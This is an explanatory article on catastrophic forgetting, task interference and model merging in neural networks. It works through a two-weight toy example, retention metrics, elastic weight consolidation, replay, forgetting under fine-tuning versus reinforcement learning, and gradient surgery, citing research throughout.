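# Catastrophic forgetting and task interference, and whether model merging avoids them without retraining

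## What are forgetting, interference and merging?

Catastrophic forgetting occurs when a neural network loses much of its earlier ability after later training on something else. Task interference occurs when weight changes that help with one task hurt performance on another. It arises when one network learns several tasks together and when engineers merge networks that learned their tasks separately. Model merging means computing one set of weights from several trained networks, in the hope that the resulting network keeps every skill without further training.

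### Weights, loss and fine-tuning

A neural network turns an input into an output using a long list of adjustable numbers, its weights. Large language models have billions of them. The loss is a number that measures how badly the network does on a set of examples. Training repeatedly calculates which small change to each weight would lower the loss, then makes that change. Nothing in this procedure protects an ability that the examples don't require.

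People rarely train a large network from scratch for each task. They usually start with a base model, already trained on a broad collection of text or images, and fine-tune it, which means continuing to train it on a narrower dataset. A base model fine-tuned on one task or domain is called a specialist (many papers say "expert"). Subtracting each of the base model's weights from the corresponding weight in the specialist gives the task vector, τ, which contains everything that fine-tuning changed.

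### Three ways to get several skills into one network

Suppose a team wants one model that can write code and read scientific papers. The team can train it on code first and then on science, which is called sequential fine-tuning. Each round needs only the new data, but the second may erase what the model learned in the first. Alternatively, the team can train once on all the data together, which is called joint training or multi-task learning. The loss then includes every task throughout training, but the team must hold all the data, choose the proportions, and train again whenever it adds a skill.

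Merging is the remaining option. The team fine-tunes a separate copy of the base model for each skill and then does arithmetic on the weights. In the simplest recipes, the merged weights are

θ = θ₀ + λ(τ₁ + τ₂ + … + τₙ),

where θ₀ is the base model and λ is the merge coefficient. Setting λ = 1/n gives the plain average of the n specialists, and λ = 1 adds the task vectors in full. The result costs no more to run than one specialist. As Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, point out, this separates merging from an ensemble, which runs every model and combines their predictions.

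Morrison, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Merge to Learn*, compared three ways to improve the scientific reading of Tülu, a general-purpose assistant built on the Llama 2 7B base model. Tülu scored 49.9 on general tests and 27.9 on science. Further fine-tuning on science data raised the science score to 40.6 but lowered the general score to 33.7, an example of forgetting. Retraining from the base model on old and new data together produced scores of 50.6 on general tests and 37.8 on science, and took 11,766 training steps across the five data mixtures they tried. To merge, they fine-tuned a copy of Llama 2 on the science data alone and added its scaled task vector to Tülu. The merged model scored 47.1 on general tests and 38.2 on science, and took 479 training steps.

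But when they added task vectors for coding and safety as well, the science score fell to 26.6, slightly below where Tülu had started. This is interference within a merge, and it can be much more severe. In *Train Separately, Merge Together*, Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues (2026) extended another 7B model with maths, code, tool use and safety. The starting model averaged 31.3 over seven categories of test. Sequential training raised the average to 45.3, and retraining on all the new data raised it to 47.8. Merging reached 36.9, but only 6.5 when some of the specialists had first gone through a large extra round of pretraining on their own domains. A merge collapse occurs when a merged model scores far below its specialists, and often below the base model too.

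Developers merge anyway, partly because the alternatives are awkward to maintain. *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026) describes a company model at the 32-billion-parameter scale whose developers first tried joint reinforcement learning on several rewards, but had to search for a new balance between the rewards each time they added a capability. They then trained one specialist per reward and merged the specialists, so adding a capability required training one more specialist and searching for merging coefficients. Merging can also preserve most of the specialists' performance. *Command A* (2025), the report on a released 111-billion-parameter language model, gives an average performance drop of 1.8% from the specialists to the merged model.

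### Two weights, two tasks

A model with two weights is enough to show where these differences come from. Let the base model sit at (w₁, w₂) = (0, 0), and let the two tasks have these losses:

- Task A: ½[10(w₁ − 1)² + w₂²], which is zero at a = (1, 0).
- Task B: ½[w₁² + 10(w₂ − 1)²], which is zero at b = (0, 1).

The 10s and 1s are curvatures, which set how steeply the loss rises as a weight moves away from its best value. Task A is much more sensitive to w₁ than to w₂, and task B is the reverse. The base model has a loss of 5 on each task.

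Training on A until the loss stops falling brings the weights to (1, 0). Training then continues on B alone. The weight w₂ rises to 1, as it should for B, but w₁ falls back to 0, because B's loss is slightly lower there and A's loss is no longer part of the training. Once w₂ has reached 1, moving w₁ from 1 to 0 lowers B's loss by 0.5 and raises A's by 5. The model ends at b, where A's loss is 5.5, higher than before any training.

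Now merge instead. The task vectors are τ_A = (1, 0) and τ_B = (0, 1).

| Weights | How to get there | Loss on A | Loss on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | base model | 5 | 5 |
| (1, 0) | specialist for A | 0 | 5.5 |
| (0, 1) | specialist for B, or A and then B | 5.5 | 0 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | average of the specialists | 1.375 | 1.375 |
| (1, 1) | sum of the task vectors | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (0.909, 0.909) | joint training | 0.455 | 0.455 |

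Averaging does badly here because it halves the change that each task mainly depends on. Adding the task vectors in full keeps both changes, so each task's loss increases only because of the change in the weight it hardly depends on. Joint training minimises the sum of the two losses, which puts both weights at 10/11.

A merge can reach that same point without joint training if it knows the curvatures. Collect them in two matrices, H_A with 10 and 1 on its diagonal and H_B with 1 and 10. At the joint solution the pulls of the two tasks cancel:

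H_A(w − a) + H_B(w − b) = 0.

Solving for w gives

w = (H_A + H_B)⁻¹(H_A a + H_B b).

With the numbers above, H_A + H_B has 11 in both diagonal entries, H_A a is (10, 0) and H_B b is (0, 10), so w = (10/11, 10/11). The formula averages the specialists, weighting each one in each direction in proportion to how much its task's loss depends on that direction.

This also holds beyond the toy example. Si, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *NAN*, derive the same expression for a linear model trained with squared error, where it holds exactly and the curvature matrix comes from the input data. *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* (2026) proves it for any two losses that are close to quadratic around the base model. In that proof, ordinary weighted averaging is the special case where both tasks have the same curvature everywhere. When the curvatures differ, one coefficient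 for all directions is generally not enough. The toy example makes merging look slightly better than it should on this point, because its two tasks are mirror images and tuning λ to 10/11 happens to reach the joint solution. If B's curvature in w₁ rises from 1 to 5, the joint solution moves to (0.667, 0.909), which no single λ can reach.

Many published methods amount to different approximations of the curvature matrix H. *CrossMean* (Eliasof, 2026) writes a broad set of them as one linear system of this form for each layer of the network. Averaging and simple addition of task vectors use the identity matrix in place of the curvature, which treats all directions alike. Fisher merging estimates the importance of each weight separately, and RegMean uses statistics of the inputs to each layer. Approximation is unavoidable at scale because the full curvature matrix of a 7-billion-weight model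 would have about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries. Real losses are also only roughly quadratic.

Even when the curvatures are known exactly, there may be no weights that give a low loss on both tasks. If every weight in the example instead has curvature 10 in both tasks, each task's loss is 5 times the squared distance from its optimum. The two optima are √2 apart, so any choice of weights is at least √2/2 from one of them, and at least one task has a loss of 2.5 or more. The midpoint gives exactly 2.5 on both. Averaging, curvature-weighted merging and joint training all produce the midpoint, while adding the task vectors in full gives a loss of 5 on each task, the same as the base model.

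No method of setting these two weights can bring both losses below 2.5, so doing better on both tasks would require more weights. In the original version, by contrast, the average had a loss of 1.375 when 0.455 was achievable, so two thirds of its loss was avoidable. When a real merge does poorly, comparing it with joint training on the same data is one way to tell whether the merge was poor or the tasks really do compete, although joint training of a large network may not find the best compromise.

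### Measuring what survives

Loss is convenient for a toy, but studies of real models mostly report test scores. Retention on a task is the merged model's score divided by the score of that task's specialist. He, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *MergeBench*, a benchmark for merging language models, average it over n tasks and call the result normalized performance:

(1/n) Σᵢ (score of the merged model on task i) / (score of specialist i on task i).

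A value of 1, or 100%, means that the merged model matches its specialists on average. Some papers report the same ratio as a loss relative to the specialist. *An Empirical Study and Theoretical Explanation on Task-Level Model-Merging Collapse* (Cao, Ran and colleagues, 2026) subtracts 1 from the ratio, so a retention of 92% becomes −8%.

Base retention measures how well a merged or fine-tuned model keeps the base model's other abilities. It is the model's score on general tests divided by the base model's score on the same tests. He and colleagues use tests of general knowledge, reading comprehension, question answering and French-to-English translation, none of which their specialists were trained for. The two measures can differ, since a merge may keep its specialists' coding and maths skills while its translation gets worse.

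Two merges can have the same average retention even if one of them has ruined a task. Suppose five specialists each score 80 on their own task. A merge that scores 67.2 on all five has an average retention of 84%, and so does one that scores 78 on four of them and 24 on the fifth. Cao and colleagues saw a similarly uneven result when they averaged eight specialists built on the language model Qwen2.5-7B. The average loss was 17.4%. Two of the tasks lost 2% or less, but accuracy on WNLI, a yes-or-no test of language understanding, fell from 78.9 to 19.7, far below what guessing would give.

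Retention also doesn't start from zero, because the base model usually scores something before any fine-tuning. In one of the comparisons by Si and colleagues, the base image model scored 62.3 on SUN397, a scene-recognition dataset. The specialist scored 75.3, and a merge that added the scaled task vectors of eight specialists scored 55.2. The merge's retention was 73%, below the base model's 83%, so a retention of 73% doesn't mean that the merge kept most of what fine-tuning added.

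One remedy is to measure the share of the specialist's gain that the merge keeps:

(merged score − reference score) / (specialist score − reference score).

*Altair-Nidhogg* (Khan, R and P, 2026) uses this measure with a plain fine-tune as the reference. With the base model as the reference, the SUN397 merge scores −55%, which much more fairly describes a merge that made the model worse at the task. The measure becomes unreliable when the specialist barely improved, because the denominator is then close to zero.

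High retention also doesn't mean the merged model is good. *From Memorization to Parameter Interference* (2025) gives the example of weak specialists that score around 60% and merge into a model with about the same score, so retention is near 100%. Better specialists at 90% might merge into a model at 85%, with only 94.4% retention, but most people would prefer that model. Retention is reliable for comparing merging methods on the same set of specialists, but much less so for comparing different sets.

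A merged model can match a specialist's score on a task while getting different questions right. If each answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, they may share as few as 60 correct answers. *Learning Not To Interfere* (2026) therefore measures consistency, the fraction of the specialist's correct answers that the merged model also gets right. With 60 shared answers, consistency is 75%, even though retention is 100%.

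### What "without retraining" can mean

Definitions of merging agree on the arithmetic but differ on how much additional optimization and data they allow. Song and Zheng define it as combining parameters "without additional training". Crisostomi (2026), in the doctoral thesis *Model Merging*, allows "little or no optimization" and no additional training data. He and colleagues rule out only retraining on the original task data, and their benchmark includes methods that use samples of that data. A claim that a merge works without retraining can therefore mean quite different things, depending on the definition.

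The strictest merging methods use only the models' weights. The clearest case is averaging the specialists' weights equally, which requires no examples and no choices beyond which specialists to include.

Most methods called "data-free" also have a merge coefficient that someone has to choose. In the two-weight example, settling on λ = 10/11 requires measuring both losses at several values of λ, which requires examples of both tasks. With real models, people likewise build several candidate merges, score them on validation data and keep the best. This trains no weights, but the scoring takes time. He et al. timed eight methods on a 3-billion-parameter model and found that this search can take longer than the merging itself.

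Other methods run data through the networks to decide how to combine them. RegMean passes a small set of unlabelled inputs through each specialist, records the intermediate values that enter each layer, and solves for the merged layer in one step. These forward passes compute outputs without changing any weights. Fisher merging also computes gradients for each specialist, but only to estimate how much each weight matters. For such methods, He and colleagues supplied 1,000 examples from the original training data, which someone who downloads specialists from the internet may not have.

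In the loosest sense of "without retraining", the merge itself uses gradient steps, as training does. Some methods adjust much more than others. AdaMerging, which Si and colleagues class as training-based, fits merge coefficients for each layer on unlabelled test inputs, so it adjusts a small set of numbers and leaves the task vectors unchanged. ProDistill trains the merged model layer by layer to imitate the specialists, so it avoids retraining only in the sense that nobody repeats the original training on labelled data.

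## Why does training on a new task erase an old one?

Suppose a network has finished training on task A and now trains on task B. Each training step changes the weights by

θ ← θ − η∇L_B(θ),

where ∇L_B is the gradient (the slope of task B's loss with respect to each weight) and η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. Task A doesn't appear in this formula. But both tasks use the same weights, so the step also changes the network's outputs on A's inputs. For a small step, A's loss changes by about −η∇L_A·∇L_B. If the two gradients point in similar directions, A improves along with B. If they point in opposing directions, A gets worse, and nothing in B's training corrects this.

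### Which weight changes do harm

When A's training ends, ∇L_A is close to zero, so the first few steps on B cost A very little. The damage builds up as the weights move further away. Let θ_A be the weights after training on A, and let Δ be the total change since then. Expanding A's loss around θ_A gives

L_A(θ_A + Δ) ≈ L_A(θ_A) + ∇L_A(θ_A)ᵀΔ + ½ΔᵀH_AΔ,

where H_A is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of A's loss. The gradient term vanishes at the optimum, which leaves

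forgetting of A ≈ ½ΔᵀH_AΔ.

H_A has a set of perpendicular directions, each with its own curvature hᵢ. If Δ moves the weights a distance cᵢ along direction i, the estimate becomes ½Σhᵢcᵢ². The weights can therefore move a long way in a flat direction with little forgetting, while even a short move in a steep direction causes substantial forgetting. Doubling Δ quadruples the estimated forgetting. In the two-weight example, training on B moved both weights by 1, and the steep weight accounted for 5 of the 5.5 points of forgetting on A.

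This estimate is accurate only near θ_A, and only if A's training reached a minimum. A pretrained language model is generally not at the minimum for each of its abilities, so the gradient term is not zero and fine-tuning can happen to improve some of them. *Interference and Retention in Continual Learning* (Störk, 2026) gives an exact version that keeps the gradient term and replaces H_A with a weighted average of the curvature along the straight line from the old weights to the new ones.

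### The first experiments

Psychologists found the problem while using neural networks as models of human memory. In 1989, McCloskey and Cohen trained a small network on the 17 single-digit addition problems that involve a one, until it answered all of them correctly. They then trained it on the 17 problems that involve a two. After a single round of this training, the network could no longer answer the first set properly. Even its answers to 1 + 2 and 2 + 1, which were in both sets, got worse at first.

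McCloskey and Cohen's second experiment copied a 1959 study in which people learned a list of word pairs and then a second list with the same first words but new partners. After the same amount of practice on the second list, people still remembered about half of the first list, but the network had lost almost all of it. The network learned everything when they trained it on both lists together, so one set of weights could handle both, but training on one list after the other didn't find it. They tried adding hidden units, changing the learning rate and freezing some of the weights, but none of these solved the problem.

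Ratcliff reported similar results in 1990 with networks that had to recognise items they had studied. One round of training on new items was enough to erase what the networks had learned well about old ones, and adding hidden units didn't help. The networks also got worse at telling studied items from items they had never seen, whereas people get better at this as they learn.

Researchers at the time mostly blamed overlap in the hidden layers. Each hidden unit responds to many inputs, so a weight change made for one input alters the outputs for others.

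### Measuring overlap on the old task's inputs

Störk makes this idea precise in a setting where the network's features are fixed and only a final linear layer learns. Let φ(x) be the features of input x. Changing the final layer's weights by Δ changes the output on x by Δᵀφ(x). If the network had solved A perfectly, this change is also its new error. Under squared loss, the forgetting is half the average squared error over A's inputs:

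forgetting of A = ½ΔᵀΣ_AΔ, where Σ_A is the average of φ(x)φ(x)ᵀ over A's inputs.

This has the same form as the second-order formula, but it is exact for a change of any size. Σ_A records which combinations of features A's inputs activate and how strongly, and it contains no labels. A change that doesn't alter the output on any of A's inputs doesn't affect performance on A, however large it is.

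Comparing two tasks' weight changes directly can therefore be misleading. Suppose there are three features, and half of A's inputs activate only the first while the other half activate only the second. A requires an output of 1 for the first kind of input and 0 for the second, so training from zero weights gives the task vector (1, 0, 0). If B then changes the weights by (0, 1, 0), the two changes are orthogonal and have no weight in common, but A's loss rises by 0.25 because the second kind of input now produces an output of 1 instead of 0. If B instead changes the weights by (0, 0, 100), A's loss doesn't change. A's task vector shows which weights had to change, but A's inputs are needed to determine which had to stay the same.

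The result also extends beyond linear layers. Störk shows that for any network that has solved A, forgetting under squared loss is half the average squared change in the network's outputs on A's inputs. Under cross-entropy, the loss that language models use, forgetting on a fully learned A equals the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the old and new predictions on A's data. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another.

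These are mathematical identities, so the measured forgetting matched the formula to machine precision over 160 pairs of linear tasks, as expected. Networks whose features also change are a more informative test of the fixed-curvature approximation. The correlation between predicted and actual forgetting was 0.93–0.95 in a shallow network at moderate step sizes, but fell to about 0.4 in deeper ones.

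When an old task A and a new task B rely on the same features but require different outputs from them, protecting A only shifts the loss to B. In one of Störk's experiments, ordinary training on B raised A's loss by 13.94. Restricting B's training to changes that were harmless for A kept A's loss at practically zero but left B with a loss of 13.94.

### Putting the old task back into training

In 2017, Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which adds an approximation of A's loss to B's training:

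L(θ) = L_B(θ) + (c/2) Σₖ Fₖ(θₖ − θ_A,ₖ)².

The constant c sets how strongly to protect A. Fₖ, the Fisher information of weight k, is the average squared derivative of the log-probability of an answer with respect to that weight, measured on A's data. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) derives a closely related penalty by expanding the KL divergence on the old task to second order, which gives ½ΔᵀFΔ, then keeping only the diagonal of F.

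EWC needs A's data only once, to compute the importance weights. It then has to store two numbers for every weight in the network, and training on B has to include the penalty from the start. Dropping the off-diagonal terms also loses information. If A's inputs always activate two features equally, raising one weight by 1 and lowering the other by 1 leaves A's loss unchanged, but the diagonal penalty is 1 (with c = 1). Raising both by 1 increases A's loss by 2, but the penalty is still 1.

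Replay is more direct because it mixes examples of A into the training on B, so each step includes A's gradient again. It requires A's data, or a good substitute, throughout training. In the 1990s Robins proposed generating artificial examples to replace the old data, which is easy with language models because they can generate text resembling their training data.

Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on about 200,000 examples of Verilog, a language for describing computer hardware. To obtain replay data, they had the model generate text from only the marker that begins a text. They then penalised the KL divergence between the original and fine-tuned models on these samples, which almost eliminated the drop in scores on tests of science and general knowledge. Training the model to predict another model's pretraining text was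 worse than using no replay, perhaps because that text was also a new distribution to learn.

However, replay can't add capacity to a network that has none to spare. Marek and colleagues pretrained a network of 6 million weights on 17,000 tokens per weight, far more than usual, and then taught it Spanish. Even with replay, it could only improve at Spanish by getting worse at English. A network pretrained on 20 tokens per weight improved at Spanish without that loss. They also found that a lower learning rate reduces forgetting but requires many more training steps.

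### Forgetting in today's language models

Developers mostly fine-tune language models in two ways. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate answers written by a person or another model. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own answers, and training makes the better-scoring ones more likely. Training on the model's own current outputs is called on-policy training.

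Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, compared the two on Llama and Qwen models with up to 8 billion weights. They trained each model on one task and measured its gain there and its average drop on the other tasks, which included mathematics and safety. The SFT answers came from a 70-billion-weight Llama model. For RL they used GRPO, a common algorithm that scores each answer relative to others for the same question. The larger models gave these results, in percentage points:

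| Model | New task | SFT gain | SFT drop elsewhere | RL gain | RL drop elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Instruction following | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | General knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Arithmetic puzzles | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Instruction following | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | General knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
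| Qwen 2.5 7B | Arithmetic puzzles | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

A negative drop means that performance improved. Models trained with RL usually learned the new task at least about as well as those trained with SFT and forgot very little, although SFT produced larger gains on instruction following.

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, found the same gap. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, and a robot model with 7 billion weights on picking up a can. For each method, they trained many models with different settings to compare forgetting at equal skill on the new task. Larger models didn't help, as SFT on the chemistry questions showed the same trade-off at 3, 7 and 14 billion weights.

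They argue that forgetting depends on how far the fine-tuned model has moved from the base model, measured by the KL divergence on the new task's prompts. The divergence is large when fine-tuning has made the base model's usual answers unlikely. To test this with many more runs, they built a small network that classified handwritten digits as even or odd and also recognised clothing. For an image of an even digit, any even digit counted as a correct label, and the pretrained network had learned to spread its answers over all five. SFT might teach it to answer 0 for every even digit, which is equally accurate but far from what the base model did. RL rewards every correct label, so it can leave the spread mostly unchanged.

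They then fine-tuned only on the digits and measured the loss of skill on clothing. A quadratic function of the KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, while measures of how much the weights had changed explained 34–58%. One of these measures scaled each weight's change by its Fisher information on the old task, much as EWC does, but explained only 58%. This is roughly what one would expect if the weights had moved too far for a local estimate of curvature to be accurate. In the language models, the KL divergence explained 71% of the variation.

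Shenfeld and colleagues also computed which correct labels would change the small network least, and used them for SFT. SFT on these labels caused less forgetting than RL did, so RL has no special protection against forgetting.

Chen and colleagues agree that on-policy data is what matters, but they explain it differently. They treat the model's answers as a mixture of two clusters, one for old behaviour and one for the new task. SFT covers the new answers partly by taking probability from the old cluster. RL samples from both clusters and can move the new one towards the target while leaving the old one mostly in place. In their simulation, this only worked if the model started with two clusters. With a single cluster, RL caused slightly more forgetting than SFT.

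Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, prove a version of this. If β is the share of probability on old behaviour, and the old and new behaviours don't overlap, SFT on new data alone minimises log(1/(1 − β)) plus terms that don't depend on β. The minimum is at β = 0, so the old behaviour disappears even if the model represents it perfectly. Adding a fraction r of old examples moves the minimum to β = r. For RL, the proof assumes the target already contains the old behaviour, as it would with a penalty for moving away from the base model. But Shenfeld and colleagues used no such penalty, and Chen and colleagues found that removing it made little difference except for Llama on instruction following. *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting in Visual Continual Learning with Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2026) also reports no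 large drop in performance without it. The proof therefore explains forgetting in SFT better than it explains why RL usually avoids it.

Chen and colleagues tested the KL explanation on their two smaller models. RL had the lowest KL divergence and forgot the least in all six combinations of model and task, as Shenfeld and colleagues would predict. But the prediction did not hold when comparing two kinds of SFT, one using another model's answers and one using correct answers that the initial model had written itself. In four of the six combinations, the version with the larger KL divergence forgot less. The overall correlation between KL divergence and forgetting was only 0.52, although each KL estimate used just 100 examples.

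Training on the initial model's own correct answers doesn't fit either account neatly. Keeping only the correct samples gives, in theory, the nearest distribution that is always right, but this training moved the models a long way and caused severe forgetting. Regenerating the answers at the start of each pass through the data largely fixed the problem, probably because repeated training on a fixed set of answers pushes the model well past the distribution they came from.

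Störk's result suggests why the KL divergence on the new task only sometimes predicts forgetting. Forgetting equals the KL divergence on the old task's data. The new task's prompts are a convenient substitute, since nobody can list everything a language model could do before, but they only work if the model's behaviour changes by similar amounts on both tasks. Shenfeld and colleagues say they don't know what mechanism connects the KL divergence on the new task to forgetting.

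Later results also show that RL can cause a lot of forgetting. Luo and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-4B, a model that reads images and text, on a sequence of five recent tasks chosen to be unfamiliar to it. With GSPO, another RL algorithm, accuracy averaged 70.1% right after each task but 55.9% at the end of the sequence. With SFT, it fell from 62.8% to 40.3%. *CFA* (2026) reports that RL on either of two tasks lowered the same model's worst-affected benchmark by 25.0–38.9%, while RL on a navigation task caused a drop of only about 1–2%. Both a smaller and a larger version of the model forgot much more after training on the navigation task, so size alone doesn't predict forgetting. In the simulation by Chen and colleagues, RL started to cause forgetting when the new task was very different from anything the model already did, which may be what happened here.

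Luo and colleagues reduced the forgetting with a method similar to EWC that takes less compute. They penalised changes to the weights that had moved most during earlier tasks, which requires no old data or Fisher information. Average accuracy at the end of the sequence rose to 67.3%. Protecting the same number of randomly chosen weights gave 56.2%, so which weights change matters at least as much as how many.

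### Lost knowledge or lost access

A model that stops giving the right answer may still have the information stored. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) proposed that many drops in performance occur without the loss of stored knowledge. They found that the first steps of training on a new task can disrupt how the model applies its knowledge to the old task, and that freezing the model's bottom layers reduces the damage.

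Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) give an unusually clear example of forgetting in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on invented biographies of two groups of people, A and B. The two groups had different sets of possible answers, such as different home cities. They then trained the model on new people whose answers all came from B's set. Its recall of the facts about A collapsed, partly recovered even though it never saw A again, and then slowly declined.

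In their account, all the facts share some structure, because the model answers every question about home cities in a similar way. Early training on the new people pushes this shared part towards B's answers, which moves the internal representations of all the old facts in the same direction. The facts about A remain distinct from one another, but the model now gives B's answers. The network also rescales its representations to a fixed size, so a large common shift shrinks the details that identify each individual. Once the model has learned the new people individually, the shift starts to hurt its answers about them too, and training reverses it. The slow decline comes from small changes that differ from fact to fact and accumulate. When Palit and colleagues subtracted the common shift from the model's outputs, the collapse disappeared but the slow decline remained.

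By Störk's measure, the collapse still counts as forgetting because the outputs on A's inputs changed, but it's much easier to undo. Palit and colleagues taught new facts to OLMo 2 1B, a pretrained language model, then removed the strongest direction from the change that training had made to each weight matrix. This restored most of the old facts that the model had stopped recalling, whereas removing a random direction of the same size had no effect.

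The edit also made the model lose some of the new facts. But once the model had partly learned the new facts, the edited version recalled more old facts than the unedited version at the same accuracy on the new ones. Without the edit, recall of the old facts recovered only when the new facts were arbitrary pairings of invented people with places and companies. When the new facts were about real products, whose type hints at the manufacturer, the shift stayed useful and recall of the old facts kept declining. These results come from one model with a billion weights, and the two sets of new facts differed in other ways too, so it's unclear how much of the forgetting in larger models can be reversed like this.

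## Why do tasks trained together get in each other's way?

Joint training rules out forgetting caused by missing data, but a jointly trained model can still be worse at a task than a specialist trained only on that task. Ding, Xiong and Yang (2026), in *Local Conflict, Targeted Repair*, used RL to train a 4-billion-weight Qwen3 model on maths, code, question answering and creative writing. The joint model scored 64.8 on maths and 48.6 on code, while the specialists scored 66.8 and 52.7. It did slightly better than the specialist on creative writing. These are single training runs, so the smaller gaps may be noise.

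Tasks trained together interfere with each other for three main reasons. Their gradients can point in opposing directions, one task can dominate the updates because it has larger gradients or more data, or the network can be too small to learn all the tasks well.

### Conflicting gradients

With two tasks, a joint training step moves the weights against the sum of the gradients, g_A + g_B. The cosine of the angle between them measures how well they agree:

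cos φ = g_A·g_B / (‖g_A‖ ‖g_B‖).

The gradients conflict when the cosine is negative.

If tasks A and B have gradients g_A = (3, 0) and g_B = (−1, 1), the cosine similarity between them is −0.71 and their sum is (2, 1). A step against this sum with a small learning rate η lowers A's loss by about 6η but raises B's by about η, even though the batch includes B's data.

This happens because A's gradient is about twice as long as B's. If both had the same length ‖g‖, each loss would change by −η‖g‖²(1 + cos φ), so neither would increase. In general, when the gradients conflict, the step makes B worse only if ‖g_A‖·|cos φ| is greater than ‖g_B‖, so conflict does the most harm when one task also has the larger gradient.

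Tasks can also conflict when training has succeeded. In the earlier two-weight example, the tasks' gradients cancel at the joint solution, so their cosine there is −1. Conflict is a problem when it keeps training from reaching the joint solution.

### Gradient surgery

In *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* (2020), Yu, Kumar and colleagues argued that conflicting gradients can harm training when they also differ greatly in size and the loss is highly curved. A gradient accurately predicts the effect of only a very small step, and training steps are larger. If the loss curves upwards sharply, a training step helps the task with the larger gradient less than predicted and hurts the other task more.

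Their method, PCGrad, changes the gradients before each update:

1. Compute each task's gradient separately on the current batch.
2. For each task i, go through the other tasks in random order. If gᵢ·gⱼ is negative, replace gᵢ with gᵢ − (gᵢ·gⱼ/‖gⱼ‖²)gⱼ, where gⱼ is the other task's original gradient. This removes the part of gᵢ that points against gⱼ. If the gradients don't conflict, leave gᵢ alone.
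3. Add up the resulting gradients and pass the sum to the usual optimiser.

In the example, A's gradient becomes (3, 0) + 1.5(−1, 1) = (1.5, 1.5), and B's becomes (−1, 1) + ⅓(3, 0) = (0, 1). The new sum is (1.5, 2.5). A step against this sum lowers A's loss by about 4.5η and B's by about η. A improves more slowly than before, but B no longer gets worse.

Yu and colleagues prove that, for two tasks with convex losses and small enough steps, PCGrad ends either at the minimum of the summed loss or at a point where the two tasks' gradients point in exactly opposite directions. The two-weight example has a curve of such points, running from one specialist to the other, and only one of them minimises the sum. Yu and colleagues expected noise in real batches to keep training from getting stuck.

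On Meta-World, a collection of simulated robot-arm tasks, PCGrad solved all of the tasks in a set of 10 and about 70% in a set of 50, while ordinary joint training solved fewer than half in either set. Training a separate network for each task eventually matched PCGrad, but needed about 2 million more samples for the smaller set and 15 million more for the larger one.

### The case for a weighted sum

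Two studies from 2022 found that much simpler training does as well. In *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning*, Kurin, De Palma and colleagues (2022) just added up the losses, but applied standard techniques for stabilising training and preventing overfitting more carefully. On Meta-World, they stored more past experience, penalised large weights and changed how they scaled the rewards. The plain sum then performed about as well as PCGrad on both sets of tasks. A run on the 50 tasks took about 15 hours, compared with more than a week for PCGrad.

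They also trained networks to recognise 40 attributes in photos of faces. PCGrad was about 35 times slower than the plain sum and no more accurate. Without measures against overfitting, training with the plain sum quickly brought every task's training loss close to its minimum, so conflict wasn't preventing the network from learning the tasks. The special methods mostly delayed overfitting, which techniques that need less computation also do.

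Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, looked at how to choose the weights in w₁L₁ + w₂L₂, the weighted sum of two tasks' losses. Different weights produce different compromises between the tasks. The best compromises, where neither task can improve without the other getting worse, form the Pareto front. If the losses are convex, each point on the front can be reached with some choice of weights, so no other method can do better. Neural networks' losses aren't convex, so whether other methods can beat weighted sums had to be tested.

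Researchers trained models to translate English into French and Chinese, varying the share of French examples from 10% to 90%. These runs traced a trade-off curve between performance on the two languages. PCGrad and four other methods designed to reduce interference between tasks landed on the same curve. Computing a separate gradient for each task also slowed training from about 12 steps a second to about 5. At that speed, the researchers could instead train a network four times as deep with a plain weighted sum of the two languages' losses, which improved the whole curve.

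### Interference in today's language models

More recent evidence from RL on language models is more favourable to gradient surgery. In *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery*, Cai, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on maths and open-ended chat together, and found that the two domains' gradients often conflicted. Applying PCGrad to the whole network raised the average test score from 25.9 to 30.1 on Llama and from 40.4 to 44.2 on Qwen. Applying it separately to each module, such as an attention block, raised the averages to 30.2 and 44.9. Maths scores barely changed with the per-module version, so the gains came mostly from chat and other tests. However, the main baseline used equal numbers of maths and chat prompts, and Xin and colleagues would expect a better-tuned mix to close some of the gap.

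Conflict can also be hard to see in a measurement of the whole network, because conflict in some parts and agreement in others can cancel out when averaged over billions of weights. Ding and colleagues found that the gradients for maths and question answering had a cosine close to zero during joint training, but consistently conflicted in some modules and agreed in others. Similarly, in neurons that both specialists had changed substantially, their changes mostly opposed each other in layers 3–6 and agreed in layers 14–21.

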